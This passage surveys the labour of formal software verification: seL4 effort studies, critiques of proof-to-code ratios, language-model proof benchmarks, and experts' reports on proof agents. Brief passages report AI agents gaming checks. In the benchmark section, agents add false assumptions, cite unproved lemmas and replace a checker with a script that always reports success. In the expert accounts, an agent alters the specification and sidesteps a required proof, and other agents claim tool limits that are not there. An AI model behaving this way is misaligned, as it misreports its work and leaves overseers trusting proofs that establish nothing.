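The reduction is close to 80% where the earlier proof was largely manual. For Arm's monitor, the earlier proof covered a prototype only about half the size. For Komodo, where the earlier tool was also highly automated, the reduction is 13%. The security proofs shrank the most. SeKVM's required 3,000 lines, while Spoq2 needs 165 lines that define the properties. Most of what people still write describes the machine's registers and memory. The longest run took a little over four hours on a desktop computer. The work also uncovered two bugs in SeKVM, which its developers fixed.

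But these figures count lines, not hours, and the remaining lines include the hardest ones. Yang and colleagues say that revising the invariants was the most laborious part, took weeks, and requires a deep understanding of both systems and formal methods. Spoq2 also proves less than full functional correctness, and users have to trust its 9,000-line proof checker as well as the solver. It automates most of the proof, but people still have to find the invariants, which also took most of the effort in the longer stage of the seL4 proof.

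### What predicts the size of a proof

Before a company commits to a proof, it needs to estimate how long the work will take. A group of researchers including Mark Staples, Ross Jeffery, Daniel Matichuk and Gerwin Klein looked for a way to do this using the seL4 files, which record the history of a very large proof in detail. *Provably Trustworthy Systems*, by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, summarizes three of the group's studies.

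In the first, the researchers took each seL4 system call and extracted only the parts of the specifications and the C code that it uses. The length of the specifications grew almost in proportion to the length of the C, with a correlation of 0.95 for the executable specification and 0.92 for the abstract one, where 1 is a perfect match. The researchers also tried function points, an international standard for estimating the size of software from its requirements before it is written. Function points had a correlation of only 0.19 with the length of the C, which could easily be chance, and did little better with the specifications. seL4 has no conventional requirements document, so the researchers counted function points from the user manual, which may have weakened the result. Earlier research on other software had mostly found a poor match too.

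The second study compared the length of a proof with the labor it took. For six parts of the seL4 proof and three specifications, the number of lines accounted for 91% of the variation in person-weeks. For 24 individual contributions, measured by self-reported effort, the figure was 93%. But the number of lines per week differed considerably between the two analyses. Length is therefore a reasonable measure of labor within one project, but the results don't support converting lines into weeks at a standard rate.

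The third study asked what makes a proof long. For each lemma, the researchers counted the distinct definitions that its statement depends on and the lines needed to prove it. They did this for four parts of the seL4 work and for two unrelated Isabelle projects. In all six, the length of the proof grew roughly with the square of the size of the statement:

*L* ≈ *a s*² + *b s* + *c*

Here *s* is the number of definitions, *L* is the number of lines of proof, and *a*, *b* and *c* are constants fitted to each project. When *s* is large the first term dominates, so a statement with twice as many definitions needs about four times as much proof. In the part of seL4 that establishes invariants on the abstract specification, the formula explained 94% of the variation in proof length. We would expect quadratic growth if every operation has to preserve every invariant.

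Lemmas often mention details that their proofs never use, and in most projects the relation was much weaker until the researchers excluded those details from *s*. They could do so only because the proofs already existed, so someone estimating a new project would have to guess which details will matter. The constants also varied widely between projects. A later study by Blanchette and colleagues tested the relation on about 200 entries in a public archive of Isabelle proofs and found a good fit in only about 50, although proofs about software were the most common among the best fits.

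Together, the three studies suggest that the labor of a proof grows with the square of the size of the specification. *Provably Trustworthy Systems* does not offer this as a way to predict labor, partly because the studies measured slightly different things. For example, the first counted lines of specification for each system call, while the third counted definitions for each lemma. The most realistic use is probably within a single project, where a team could prove a representative part, fit the constants to it, and use them to estimate the rest. For a new kind of software, a team would have no data to fit the constants to, and Klein and colleagues expect teams to underestimate the labor most in these cases.

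### Heiser's case against the proof-to-code ratio

Papers on new verification tools often compare proof-to-code ratios. Heiser calls this a "benchmarking crime" in *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* (2025). He criticizes a table, from a peer-reviewed paper he does not name, that gives seL4 a ratio of 20 and several newer systems ratios between 5 and 15. Readers would naturally conclude that the newer methods need only a fraction of the work.

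Heiser objects that the ratio leaves out how much the specification demands. Consider a function that sorts a list of numbers. A weak specification requires only that the result be in ascending order and have the same length as the input. A stronger one also requires every number in the result to come from the input, but the function could still turn 1, 0, 1 into 0, 0, 1. A complete specification also requires each number to occur as often in the result as in the input. The code is the same in all three cases, but the specification and the proof get longer. A low ratio can therefore mean that a team worked efficiently or that it proved very little.

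Heiser also obtained the sizes of the specifications, which allow a different comparison. The table below gives sizes in thousands of lines. Its last column divides proof length by the square of specification length, scaled so that seL4 is 1.

| System | Main proof method | Code | Specification | Proof | Proof-to-code ratio | Proof for its squared specification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | Proof assistant | 8.5 | 4.9 | 165 | 19 | 1 |
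| CertiKOS, a verified kernel | Proof assistant | 6.5 | 1.4 | 95 | 15 | 7.1 |
| SeKVM | Proof assistant | 3.8 | 1.7 | 24 | 6.4 | 1.2 |
| Ironclad, a forerunner of IronFleet | SMT solver | 7.0 | 3.5 | 33 | 4.8 | 0.4 |
| First unnamed system | SMT solver | 0.5 | 0.6 | 5 | 10 | 2.0 |
| Second unnamed system | SMT solver | 4.6 | 2.3 | 11 | 2.3 | 0.3 |

By the usual ratio of proof to code, CertiKOS needed somewhat less proof than seL4, but it needed seven times as much relative to the square of its specification's size. SeKVM appears to have needed a third as much proof as seL4 by the first measure and slightly more by the second.

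The last column is no more trustworthy as a ranking, though. It applies the quadratic relation to whole systems that different teams specified in different languages, but that relation came from individual lemmas, and its constants differed widely between projects. Heiser acknowledges that the study covered only proof assistants and that six systems are too few to support firm conclusions. Heiser, one of seL4's creators, also has a stake in the comparison because seL4 has the worst ratio of the six. These problems don't make the ratio a better measure, because the sorting example doesn't depend on any particular formula. The counts are also uncertain. The second unnamed system had a ratio of 7.5 in the original paper but has 2.3 in Heiser's table, which uses updated sizes for some systems.

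The two Paris rail projects offer a fairer test, because they used the same method to prove the same kind of property. People had to guide about 26 proofs per thousand lines of Ada on Line 14 and only 9 on the Roissy shuttle, a drop of roughly 65%. If lines of B count as proof, the ratio of proof to code fell by only about an eighth, from 1.3 to 1.2. The ratio misses most of the improvement because it counts lines written by tools the same as lines written by people, and Siemens's tools wrote nearly two thirds of the B at Roissy. Without the generated lines, the Roissy ratio is about 0.4.

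So the ratio can fail even when the specifications are alike, a different problem from the one in Heiser's sorting example. Generated code distorts the ratio in the other direction. HACL\* has a ratio of 2.1, but its F\* files contain the programs and specifications as well as the proofs, and a tool produces several versions of the C from one generic implementation. In a related project, Noise\*, 40,000 lines of F\* cover a family of 59 key-exchange protocols. Ahman and colleagues calculate that generating every variant would yield more than three million lines of C. The ratio would then be about 0.01, although the proof would be no easier.

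If labor does grow with the square of the specification's size, dividing a system into independent parts should greatly reduce the labor needed to verify it. Suppose a system whose specification has size *S* takes labor *V* to verify, where *V* is proportional to *S*². Each of *k* equal parts has a specification of size *S*/*k* and takes *V*/*k*², so all *k* together take *V*/*k*. Heiser calls this vastly oversimplified, because the parts need specifications of their own and somebody has to prove that they work together. It does fit the experience of Everest, whose cryptographic algorithms are largely separate from one another.

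A microkernel is harder to divide because almost every part affects the others. Heiser therefore did not expect the cost of verifying a system like seL4 to fall much soon, and he thought SMT solvers had almost no chance of handling one that complex.

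## Language models tested on proofs from real systems, 2023 to 2026

Language models offer another way to automate the proofs that SMT solvers cannot finish. Researchers test them on completed projects such as seL4 by deleting the human proof of a lemma, asking a model to write a new one, and running the proof checker on it. The success rate is the share of lemmas for which the checker accepts the model's proof.

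*Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the task with a lemma about capabilities, the tokens that seL4 uses to grant access rights. It states that if the kernel's memory has no dangling pointers (references to objects that no longer exist), then swapping two capabilities does not create any. The human proof has three lines. The first replaces the name of the swap operation with its definition. The second simplifies whatever remains after applying `wp`, a command that works backward from what must hold after an operation to what must hold before it. The third ends the proof. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, two of the strongest models of late 2025, both failed to prove this lemma, even after the researchers gave them Isabelle's error messages several times. They misused `wp` and cited lemmas that do not exist. The reasoning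 is short, so the models failed mostly because they did not know seL4's own commands and lemmas well enough.

A test also has to check that the model proved the right statement. In *CAPRI* (Woodcock, Leite and colleagues, 2026), models tried to repair 12 broken Isabelle proofs in 180 runs. Isabelle accepted 144 of the results, but in six of those the model had changed text it was told to leave alone. *TLAPS-Bench* (Cheng, Tang and colleagues, 2026) caught agents adding a false assumption, from which anything can be proved, and citing a lemma without proving it. One agent replaced the checker with a script that always reported success. The benchmark therefore makes the original statements read-only and rechecks every proof in a clean copy of the system.

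### From a single attempt to an agent

In the simplest method, one-shot generation, the model receives a lemma, usually with some definitions and sample proofs, and writes a complete proof without feedback from the checker. *Selene* (Zhang, Lu and Duan, 2024), the first benchmark built from seL4, used this method. According to He and colleagues, GPT-4 proved only 20% of one set of Selene lemmas, although nearly 40% of the set needed just one line and the longest proofs in the benchmark had five lines. They also cite LLM4FSCQ, a similar test on a file system verified in Rocq, in which models such as GPT-4o reached 38%.

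Training a model on the project's other proofs helps a great deal. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) present a system called AutoReal in *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*. They had a model explain about 200,000 steps from existing seL4 proofs, then trained a small, 7-billion-parameter model on the steps and explanations. For each test lemma, they also gave it the definitions and lemmas used in the human proof. The original model proved one of 105 lemmas about the kernel's invariants. It proved six with the extra definitions and lemmas alone, 24 with training alone, and 57 with both. The model needed both examples of how seL4 proofs usually go and the relevant facts, and in this test the facts came from the human proofs.

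Retrieval finds such facts automatically by searching the project for lemmas and proofs that resemble the current goal and adding them to the prompt. Similarity is hard to judge, because two lemmas may share many words and still need different proofs. *PROMISE* (Ahn, Yeo and colleagues, 2026) compares the structure of goals rather than their wording. It replays finished proofs and stores each intermediate goal with the steps that followed it. For a new goal, it looks up similar stored goals and shows the model how their proofs continued, with the lemma names removed. A separate search supplies the names of lemmas the model can use.

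In the main example, the lemma to prove states that a call to the kernel preserves its invariants. The best match is a lemma that states the same about a variant of the kernel model, and the two have identical human-written proofs. Finding such matches is useful for maintaining seL4, where similar arguments recur often, but a new project would have few earlier proofs to search.

Both PROMISE and He and colleagues' system build a proof one step at a time and explore several possibilities. The second of these systems works as follows:

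1. The model reads the current goal and proposes 128 possible next steps.
2. Isabelle tries each step. If it rejects one, the software substitutes similar lemma names or common commands and tries again.
3. Other tools look for counterexamples to the goals that remain. A goal with a counterexample is false, so the software drops it, along with any duplicates.
4. The software ranks the remaining possibilities and continues from the best ones, up to five at a time.
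5. If the search fails, the software passes the 16 best unfinished proofs to Sledgehammer, an Isabelle tool that calls automatic provers.

The ranking uses the probabilities that the model assigned to its own steps. After *L* steps, a partial proof has the score

(log *p*₁ + log *p*₂ + … + log *p*_L) / *L*

where *p*ᵢ is the probability of step *i*. Dividing by *L* prevents a long proof from ranking low merely because it is long. Discarding hopeless goals also saves a lot of work. For one lemma about arithmetic overflow, the model proposed 8,445 steps. About 44% led to duplicates, and 52% of the rest led to false goals, so only about a quarter were worth pursuing.

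He and colleagues measured how much each part of this approach contributes, on a sample of 200 seL4 lemmas:

| Method | Lemmas proved |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek v3.2, a general-purpose model, in one shot | 5.5% |
| The same model with search | 12.5% |
| The same model with search and retrieval | 33% |
| The same model with search, retrieval and Sledgehammer | 52% |
| A small model trained on seL4, with search and Sledgehammer | 70% |

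In these systems, fixed software decides what happens next, whereas an agent leaves more of those decisions to the model. *Agentic Verification of Software Systems* (Tu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AutoRocq, an agent in which GPT-4.1 can either propose a proof step or have Rocq search for lemmas of a certain form. The model receives Rocq's error messages and a tree of the goals still open, and after three errors it looks for more information.

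One of its lemmas came from a small C program. The agent had to prove that a whole number *i* is 10, given that *i* is between −9 and 10 and that its square is at least 100. The agent searched for lemmas that compare two products and found one stating that, for non-negative numbers, a larger number has a larger square. It finished the proof in under three minutes, after 59 attempted steps, 48 of which failed. A human expert took 20 minutes to prove the same lemma.

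Stronger models need less guidance. *VeruSAGE* (Yang, Neamtu and colleagues, 2025) tested two designs on proofs about systems written in Rust and verified with Verus. One was an elaborate set of specialized agents that taught the model proof strategies. The other was an ordinary coding agent with a short prompt, access to Verus and its standard library, and a tool that detects cheating. The specialized agents greatly helped o4-mini, a small model, but Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 did better with the ordinary coding agent.

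### Success rates on seL4, Linux and Rust systems

The table gives the main results, with the best rate for each set of lemmas.

| Study | Test | Model | Success rate | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoReal, Zhang and colleagues | 660 seL4 lemmas | 7-billion-parameter model trained on seL4 | 51.7% | Up to 256 attempts per lemma |
| He and colleagues | About 2,800 seL4 lemmas | 7-billion-parameter model trained on seL4 | 77.6% | 139 minutes per successful proof on average |
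| PROMISE, Ahn and colleagues | 200 seL4 lemmas at two levels of difficulty | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 85% and 40% | About 30 model queries per lemma |
| PROMISE, Ahn and colleagues | 23 of the hardest seL4 lemmas | Untrained 7-billion-parameter model | 30% | About 30 model queries per lemma |
| AutoRocq, Tu and colleagues | 60 Linux kernel lemmas | GPT-4.1 | 20%, or 30% with an automatic prover | 30 seconds per successful proof, or 66 with the prover |
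| AutoRocq, Tu and colleagues | 641 lemmas from 131 C programs | GPT-4.1 | 30.9% | $1.22 per lemma |
| VeruSAGE, Yang and colleagues | 849 proof tasks from Rust systems | Best of four models | Over 80% | 7.2 minutes per task |

These rates can't be used to rank the systems, because each study chose its lemmas differently. The systems in the first two rows also started with different information. AutoReal received the facts used in the human proofs, while He and colleagues' system had to find them. Across seL4, AutoReal's rate ranged from 72% for one set of lemmas about access rights to 28% for lemmas connecting the specification to the C code. Its overall rate was 37% with five attempts instead of 256.

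Sledgehammer, an automated tool that predates language models, proved 40.3% of the same lemmas on its own, so the new system added 37 percentage points to reach 77.6%. That total is slightly uncertain because He and colleagues reported 2,167 lemmas proved and 692 unsolved in an earlier version of their paper, which gives 76%.

With GPT-4.1, PROMISE proved 69% and 33% of the lemmas at the two levels, which was worse than with the older GPT-3.5 Turbo. Ahn and colleagues suspect that GPT-4.1 followed their detailed prompt too closely. If so, a method designed around a weak model may limit how well a stronger one performs.

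The Linux lemmas describe short functions, such as those that copy memory or text. The 641 lemmas from C programs had no existing proofs. A language model had guessed the loop invariants, and the researchers had tested but not proved them. Some of the lemmas may therefore be false, in which case the agent's success rate on provable lemmas is higher than 30.9%.

VeruSAGE is the most encouraging of these results. It excludes functions that Verus can verify without help, so trivial proofs do not inflate the success rate. The average task has 947 lines, about half of them specification, and the deleted human proofs averaged 27 lines. In an earlier test, GPT-4o proved at most 20% of the tasks from each of three Rust systems, two of which are also in VeruSAGE. The agents also proved 33 statements that the developers of one operating system had not yet finished proving, over 90% of the unfinished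 statements the agents tried. But VeruSAGE also excludes a few of Verus's most complex features, and the agents did worse on tasks with longer human proofs.

Language models still proved few theorems in a single attempt in 2026. *Can Open-Weight LLMs Produce Kernel-Verified Coq Proofs?* (2026), a pilot study from August, gave six freely downloadable models one attempt at each of 100 Rocq theorems. The best model proved 12% and three proved none. Every theorem proved had a short or medium-length human proof.

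### Tests that leave the invariants to the model

In most of these tests, the model fills in one proof at a time within an argument people have already planned. TLAPS-Bench, published in November 2026, instead gives agents only a system's description and the property to prove. The descriptions are written in TLA+, a language for specifying concurrent and distributed systems, so the proofs are about designs rather than running code.

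One example is etcd, a database that keeps copies of its data on several servers. The servers elect a leader for each period, or term, and the agent had to prove that no term has two leaders. Induction on this property alone fails because the property does not constrain votes. The agent needed a stronger invariant, that every leader has votes from a majority of the servers and that each server votes for at most one candidate per term. Any two majorities have a server in common, so two leaders in the same term would share a voter, and since that server voted only once, they must be the same leader. This last step is easy once the invariant is known, so a benchmark that supplied the invariant would have removed much of the difficulty.

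Cheng and colleagues ran GPT models on 70 properties from 12 systems, with three attempts at each. The best model, GPT-6.1 Sol, proved 31 (44%) for $329. It proved all 15 properties of one protocol for keeping processor caches consistent. For etcd, it proved that each term has at most one leader but not that committed data survives. Across all models, 1,455 of the 2,068 failed attempts were incomplete proofs, in which the agent either had not found a strong enough invariant or had not connected its lemmas to the goal.

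The right invariant can also make a proof much shorter. One task was to prove two properties about leadership in ZooKeeper, which coordinates groups of servers. GPT-5.6 Terra wrote roughly 13,000 lines about messages and transactions and proved neither property. GPT-6 Astra proved both by treating recorded votes and acknowledgments still in transit as the same thing, a claim of support for a leader.

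The 44% is an underestimate of what agents can do with designs of this kind, because Cheng and colleagues remove properties from the test once they become too easy. The full collection has 265 properties, and AI has already proved most of those outside the set of 70. Agents can therefore find many invariants by themselves, especially for smaller protocols.

*ProsaBuddy* (2026) describes an agent that writes proofs about whether real-time tasks meet their deadlines. Its developers tested it only on lemmas that build on an existing library, because it cannot yet invent new definitions and many intermediate lemmas from scratch.

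### Why a success rate is not a labor saving

The lemmas in these tests come from projects in which people had already written the specification, found the invariants and divided the argument into provable pieces. Someone verifying a new kernel would have to do that work before a model had any lemmas to prove, and the invariants took most of the effort in the longer stage of seL4's proof. An 80% success rate on these lemmas therefore does not mean that a project needs 80% less labor.

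The lemmas are also nearly all true, since people had already proved them. In an unfinished project, some lemmas are false, and a success rate doesn't measure the work of figuring out why a proof failed.

Easy lemmas are also far more numerous than hard ones. He and colleagues' system proved 77.6% of the lemmas, but these account for only 36.2% of the lines in the human proofs. Their human proofs average about three lines, compared with about 16 for the lemmas the system failed to prove. It proved around 20% of the lemmas whose human proofs exceed ten lines.

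He and colleagues nevertheless estimate that their system reduces the effort of writing proofs by 79.8%. They gave it the first 10% of each human proof, then 20%, and so on up to 90%, and recorded when it could finish the rest. Their formula is

*η* = Σ (*p*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ₋₁)(1 − *σ*ᵢ)

where *σ*ᵢ is the fraction of the human proof supplied and *p*ᵢ is the fraction of lemmas the system can then finish. A lemma that needs no human lines counts as a saving of 100%, one that needs the first 30% counts as 70%, and one that the system never finishes counts as zero. This gives a one-line proof the same weight as a 50-line proof. The lemmas that it proved with no help contribute 77.6 of the 79.8 points, so the estimate is little more than the success rate under another name. Even with 90% of the human lines, the system finished only 86% of the proofs.

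A made-up project shows how large the gap can be. Suppose it has 1,000 lemmas, of which 800 take a person half an hour each and 200 take 12 hours each. The easy lemmas take 400 hours and the hard ones 2,400. A model that proves every easy lemma and no hard ones has a success rate of 80%, but it saves only 400 of 2,800 hours, or 14%. If the team spends another 2,800 hours on the specification, the invariants and the division into lemmas, the saving falls to 7%. More generally, the share of proof-writing time saved is

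*f e* / (*f e* + (1 − *f*) *h*)

where *f* is the fraction of lemmas the model proves, *e* is the average time a person would need for one of those, and *h* is the average time for one of the others. The success rate equals the saving only if *e* and *h* are the same.

Nobody recorded the hours spent on each seL4 lemma, but the number of lines is a reasonable substitute because it tracked labor closely within seL4. By that measure, He and colleagues' system would save about 36% of the time spent writing proofs. Sledgehammer alone covers 15% of the lines, so a team that already uses it would gain only about 21 percentage points. These figures exclude the time people spend on specifications and invariants, and on running the system and dealing with its failures.

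A model may also have seen the human proofs during training, since seL4's are public. Direct copying appears to be rare. He and colleagues found little similarity between the model's proofs and the human ones, and even among proofs of one or two lines, only 16.7% were identical. About 94% of AutoReal's successful proofs differ from the human versions. But a model could have learned from the human proofs which lemmas to use and still written a different proof. Unreleased code provides a better test. In VeruSAGE, 157 tasks came from an operating system that was not yet public when the experiments began, and the best agent proved 83% of them. That is close to its overall rate, so memorization probably explains little of its success.

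The age of the models biases the results in the other direction. The three seL4 studies from 2026 got their main results from small models, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and GPT-4.1, all much weaker than the best models of late 2026. He and colleagues suggest having a frontier model plan the proof and split it into smaller goals while a small model writes each step. That would help most with the long proofs, where their system usually fails and most of the labor is.

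## Experts working with proof agents and the time they report saving

Benchmarks leave out most of the work in a verification project. Experts who have completed whole projects with proof agents can give a better idea of how much time the agents save, and several published their figures in 2026. The most detailed account comes from Ilya Sergey, a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore.

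### How Sergey and Claude verified a borrow checker

Move is a programming language for financial software on blockchains. Its borrow checker rejects programs that could use a reference to data that no longer exists. For example, if a program creates a reference to one field of a record and then replaces the whole record, the checker rejects the program because the reference might now point to nothing. *Tracking Borrows with Regular Expressions* (Nowacki, Blackshear and colleagues, 2026) presents a new design for the checker. Sergey, a coauthor, proved the design correct in Lean with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. According to the main theorem, a program that the checker accepts will never cause certain errors when it runs, such as following a reference to data that no longer exists. The theorem does not cover other errors, such as dividing by zero.

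Sergey wrote the rules that define which programs the checker accepts, after many discussions with Move's developers. Claude wrote nearly everything else, including the definition of how Move programs run, the statement of the theorem and the proof. Nobody had proved the theorem on paper first. Sergey gave instructions in English, read outlines of the proofs and rarely wrote Lean.

They began by making a version of the rules that a computer can run, because the original rules are logical statements that Sergey could reason about but not test on a program. Claude took two days to write this version and prove that it never accepts a program that the original rules reject. Sergey then compared its results with those of the real compiler on 156 of the compiler's own test programs. This caught bad rules before anyone had spent days on a proof that was bound to fail.

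The main proof took 13 days. It depends on an invariant about the program's memory, and Claude had to prove that every kind of instruction preserves it. Whenever a case failed, Claude proposed another clause for the invariant, and Sergey kept, reworded or rejected it. The finished invariant has 35 clauses, most of which came from Claude. Each new clause meant updating dozens of lemmas in more than 30 files. Claude did best at this kind of repair work, which is also what made changes to seL4 so laborious.

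Sergey had to step in when Claude's whole approach was wrong. Claude was once stuck for hours on jumps, where separate branches of a program meet and continue with the same code. Sergey realized that the proof needed another lemma: if code passes the checker when more references might overlap, it also passes when fewer might. The proof of that lemma is about 7,200 lines long.

In another case, Claude tried to prove that all references existing at the same time are connected, which is false. The correct argument was that a write replaces a value with another of the same type, so any path that led to a field before the write still leads to one afterward. This argument later caused problems with enums, which are values that can take one of several forms with different fields, because a write could change the form and remove a field. None of the representations Claude suggested solved the problem.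 Sergey solved it by giving every value the fields of all its possible forms and filling the unused ones with defaults. Adding enums took five days, while adding vectors, which only meant repeating an existing pattern, took one.

Function calls were the hardest part. Claude ran almost non-stop for nearly two days while Sergey chose how to divide the proof into cases and stopped attempts that weren't making progress.

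The failed proofs exposed three mistakes in the rules. One was in the design itself and made the checker reject some valid programs, and the Move team fixed it. Sergey also had to make sure that the theorem's 23 assumptions about a program's starting state did not contradict one another. If they did, the theorem would be true but would not apply to any program. Claude wrote a program that tests all 23 on actual inputs, and they held for 31 test programs.

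The finished mechanisation of a regex-based borrow checker has about 39,000 lines of Lean, including 6,100 lines of tests, and took 27 working days. Sergey (2026), in the slides *Mechanising a Regex-Based Borrow Checker*, estimates that human steering was about 30% of the effort.

Sergey (2026), in *Verifying Move Borrow Checker in Lean*, estimates that the work would have taken five to six months full-time by hand, while Nowacki and colleagues estimate a person-year. At 220 working days a year, these estimates imply that Claude made the work about four or eight times as fast. Neither supports Nowacki and colleagues' conjecture that the cost of such proofs falls by a factor of ten or more. The 27 days are an uncertain measure of the labor. Sergey had other university duties at the time, so they contain less than 27 full days of work. But they also seem to leave out earlier work, since the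 slides list definitions and experiments from as early as May 2024 and rules written in December 2025.

### Other projects that experts completed

Three experts at Microsoft Research spent two weeks using agents on a more varied set of tasks (Ioannidis, Swamy and colleagues, 2026, *Proofs Promptly*). The agents wrote verified data structures for a standard library, translated unverified code into a formal language while working out its specification, and moved existing proofs to new frameworks. The experts described the problems in English, reviewed the agents' specifications and occasionally supplied a key invariant. *Proofs Promptly* estimates that the proof work would have taken "roughly half a year" by hand. The experts spent six person-weeks in total, so the speedup is about 4 if the estimate means half a year for one person, or 13 if it means half a year for all three.

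*Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* describes how Paraskevopoulou verified one step of CertiRocq, a compiler for programs written in Rocq. The step rewrites a program so that every intermediate result has a name. Claude Code wrote all 7,800 lines of the proof over four days in February 2026, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs*. Human experts had previously spent several months on the proof for a closely related step, and Claude used that proof as a template.

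*The Prover Is the Judge* covers a larger collection of code, 77,700 lines of Ada/SPARK. Agents supervised by Tobias Philipp, of the German security company secunet, produced most of it, and the verifier proved 49,280 statements about it. Three of the modules together took about 16 hours of supervision and €150 in model fees. FrodoKEM, an encryption scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, took about six of those hours. A junior developer had needed about six weeks, or 240 hours, for a comparable implementation and proof. That is 40 times as long, or about 20 times when Philipp also counts the time spent on review and on building up the agent's instructions.

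These proofs often establish much less than functional correctness. For FrodoKEM and all the network protocols, the verifier proved only that the code is free of run-time errors such as reading outside an array. The first version of the FrodoKEM code packed two bits of a message into each number, which is correct only for the smallest variant of the scheme. The verifier and the official tests for that variant accepted the code, and only the tests for the larger variants caught the mistake. Philipp also had to use separate tools to check whether the running time of the cryptographic code could leak secrets, because the proofs do not cover timing.

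The largest speedup is in *lf-lean* (2026), by Theorem, a company that develops AI for software verification. Its agents translated 1,276 statements in a textbook, *Logical Foundations*, from Rocq to Lean and proved that each translation was equivalent to the original. The company's software generated the theorem that each translation had to satisfy, so nobody had to write 1,276 specifications. The agents worked on one statement at a time, with any statements it depended on already translated and proved. Models that had to handle more than nine of these dependencies at once never succeeded.

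The agents completed 97% of the statements without help. Of the remaining 39, people solved six very difficult ones in about 15 hours, and the agents then finished the other 33, which depended on those six. Theorem estimates that the proofs alone would have taken 2.5 person-years by hand, over 350 times as long as those 15 hours.

lean-zip is a Lean version of zlib, a widely used compression library. Slides from Lean's developers describe how a general-purpose AI converted the library, passed its test suite and proved that decompressing compressed data returns the original, up to a size limit. The tests matter here, because that theorem would also hold for two functions that return their input unchanged. The slides call the conversion autonomous, but it took about 660 Claude Code sessions, according to *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software* (2026), and Kim Morrison, one of Lean's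 core developers, ran the project. Testing later found bugs outside the proved part. Without Morrison's hours or an estimate of the work by hand, there is no way to calculate a speedup.

*APAS-VERUS* (Milnes, 2026) describes verifying all 121 algorithm variants in a textbook, 81 of them parallel, in Rust with Verus. The work took one person and up to eight agents 160 days, and Milnes recorded 1,123 hours of human labor. That total includes the time spent learning Verus, but not the 309 hours already spent on an unverified Rust version. The AI cost less than $7,000 for both versions. The verified version has about 68,000 lines of executable code, 33,000 of specification and 42,000 of proof, though it assumes some facts about equality without proving them. Milnes compares the project with seL4, which took about 42 times as many hours, but doesn't estimate how long the same work would have taken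 by hand.

### Where the agents stalled

In 2025, an engineer at the verification company Galois used Claude Code and Lean to formalize a 2009 research paper about concurrent programs. The company's *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* describes the formalization at its halfway point, when it was 2,535 lines long. Claude wrote the plan and carried it out one stage at a time, and most stages needed at least one round of correction. Claude often got stuck when changing a basic definition affected much of the other code.

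The mistakes that wasted the most time were conceptual ones that Lean did not report as errors. Claude wrote its misunderstandings into the comments and later relied on them, and only someone with theorem-proving experience could sort out the resulting confusion. Although such mistakes were rare, the engineer concluded that the project had probably taken longer than it would have by hand. Waiting also wasted time, since each request took five to ten minutes, which was too short to switch to other work.

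A year later, Spiwack (2026), of the software consultancy Tweag, reported a better result in *Are we formal proofs yet?* Spiwack wrote specifications for a small SAT solver, a program that decides whether a logical formula can be true. An agent wrote nearly all the code and the proofs in Rocq. This was considerably faster than writing both by hand, but slower than writing the program without a proof.

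The specification took much of Spiwack's time. The main invariant was about 50 lines long, and its first version left some parts out, so the agent spent a long time on a proof that could not succeed. When the agent failed, it usually explained the problem well and gave a counterexample. It was also good at noticing that a proof needed a lemma in another file and adding it there, which conventional proof automation does not do.

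But Spiwack had to watch the agent closely. It altered the specification, assumed lemmas it was supposed to prove, and once duplicated the whole program to avoid proving that a revised version was correct. The proof file grew past 7,000 lines, and Spiwack no longer understood it well enough to tell whether a slow attempt was stuck or how to speed it up. A week's allowance of tokens usually ran out in less than two days, and a cheaper model gave disastrous results.

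Milnes's agents often gave up, declaring that Verus could not do something. Milnes had them test such claims in 168 experiments. In 107 of these the agents found a way to do it, and in the other 61 Verus really had the limit they claimed.

*Agentic Proof Automation* reports that agents completed 164 of 189 proof-engineering tasks, but needed human hints or edits for 16% of the ones they completed. They therefore finished about 73% of all the tasks alone. Like the benchmarks, these figures don't measure time saved.

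### The reported speedups

A speedup here is the time the work would take by hand divided by the time people spent on it with agents.

| Project | Human time with agents | Time by hand | Source of the time by hand | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Proofs Promptly*, Ioannidis and colleagues | Three people, two weeks | Roughly half a year | Authors' estimate | About 4 or 13, depending on the meaning of "half a year" |
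| Move borrow checker, Sergey | One person, 27 working days | 5 to 6 months, or a person-year | Authors' estimates | About 4 or 8 |
| Compiler step, Paraskevopoulou | One person, four days | Several months | Actual time for a similar proof | |
| FrodoKEM, *The Prover Is the Judge* | About 6 hours of supervision | About 6 weeks | Actual time of a junior developer | 20 to 40 |
| *lf-lean*, Theorem | About 15 hours | 2.5 person-years | Company's estimate from older projects | Over 350 |
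| APAS-VERUS, Milnes | One person, 1,123 hours | | Comparison with seL4 only | 42 times fewer hours than seL4 |
| lean-zip | About 660 agent sessions | | | |
| SAT solver, Spiwack | | | Author's judgment | Considerably faster |
| Concurrency paper, Galois | | | Author's judgment | Probably slower |

### How reliable the times by hand are

Theorem bases its estimate on a survey of older projects, including seL4 and CompCert, in which the median output was 2,558 lines of verified code per person-year. Theorem writes that its 215,000 lines of proof would take about 2.5 person-years at this rate, but they would take 84. The 2.5 figure instead fits the roughly 6,000 lines of the original textbook statements. The survey measured lines of code rather than lines of proof, so the textbook lines are the right ones to use, and Theorem's mistake is in its explanation rather than its estimate.

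The estimate still depends heavily on the older projects chosen for comparison. At seL4's rate of about 420 lines per person-year, the same 6,000 lines would take 14 person-years. But textbook statements, which average less than five lines each, are probably much easier to verify than a kernel, so the true figure could also be well below 2.5 person-years.

The 15 hours are just as questionable, because they cover only the six statements that people solved themselves and leave out the work of building the software that generated the theorems and ran the agents. If that work had taken, say, one person-year, the speedup would fall from 350 to about 2.5. Theorem answers that the same software can handle other programs, which would spread the work of building it over many projects. That is a reasonable argument about future savings, but the work still belongs in the total for this project.

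Milnes's comparison with seL4 is weaker still as a measure of what AI saves, because the two projects did different work. Textbook algorithms are largely independent of one another and come with informal proofs, unlike the parts of a microkernel. Milnes also calculates seL4's rate of proof writing by dividing 480,000 lines of proof by 22.5 person-years. The team had written only about 200,000 lines after that much work, so the calculation makes proof writing by hand look more than twice as fast as it was.

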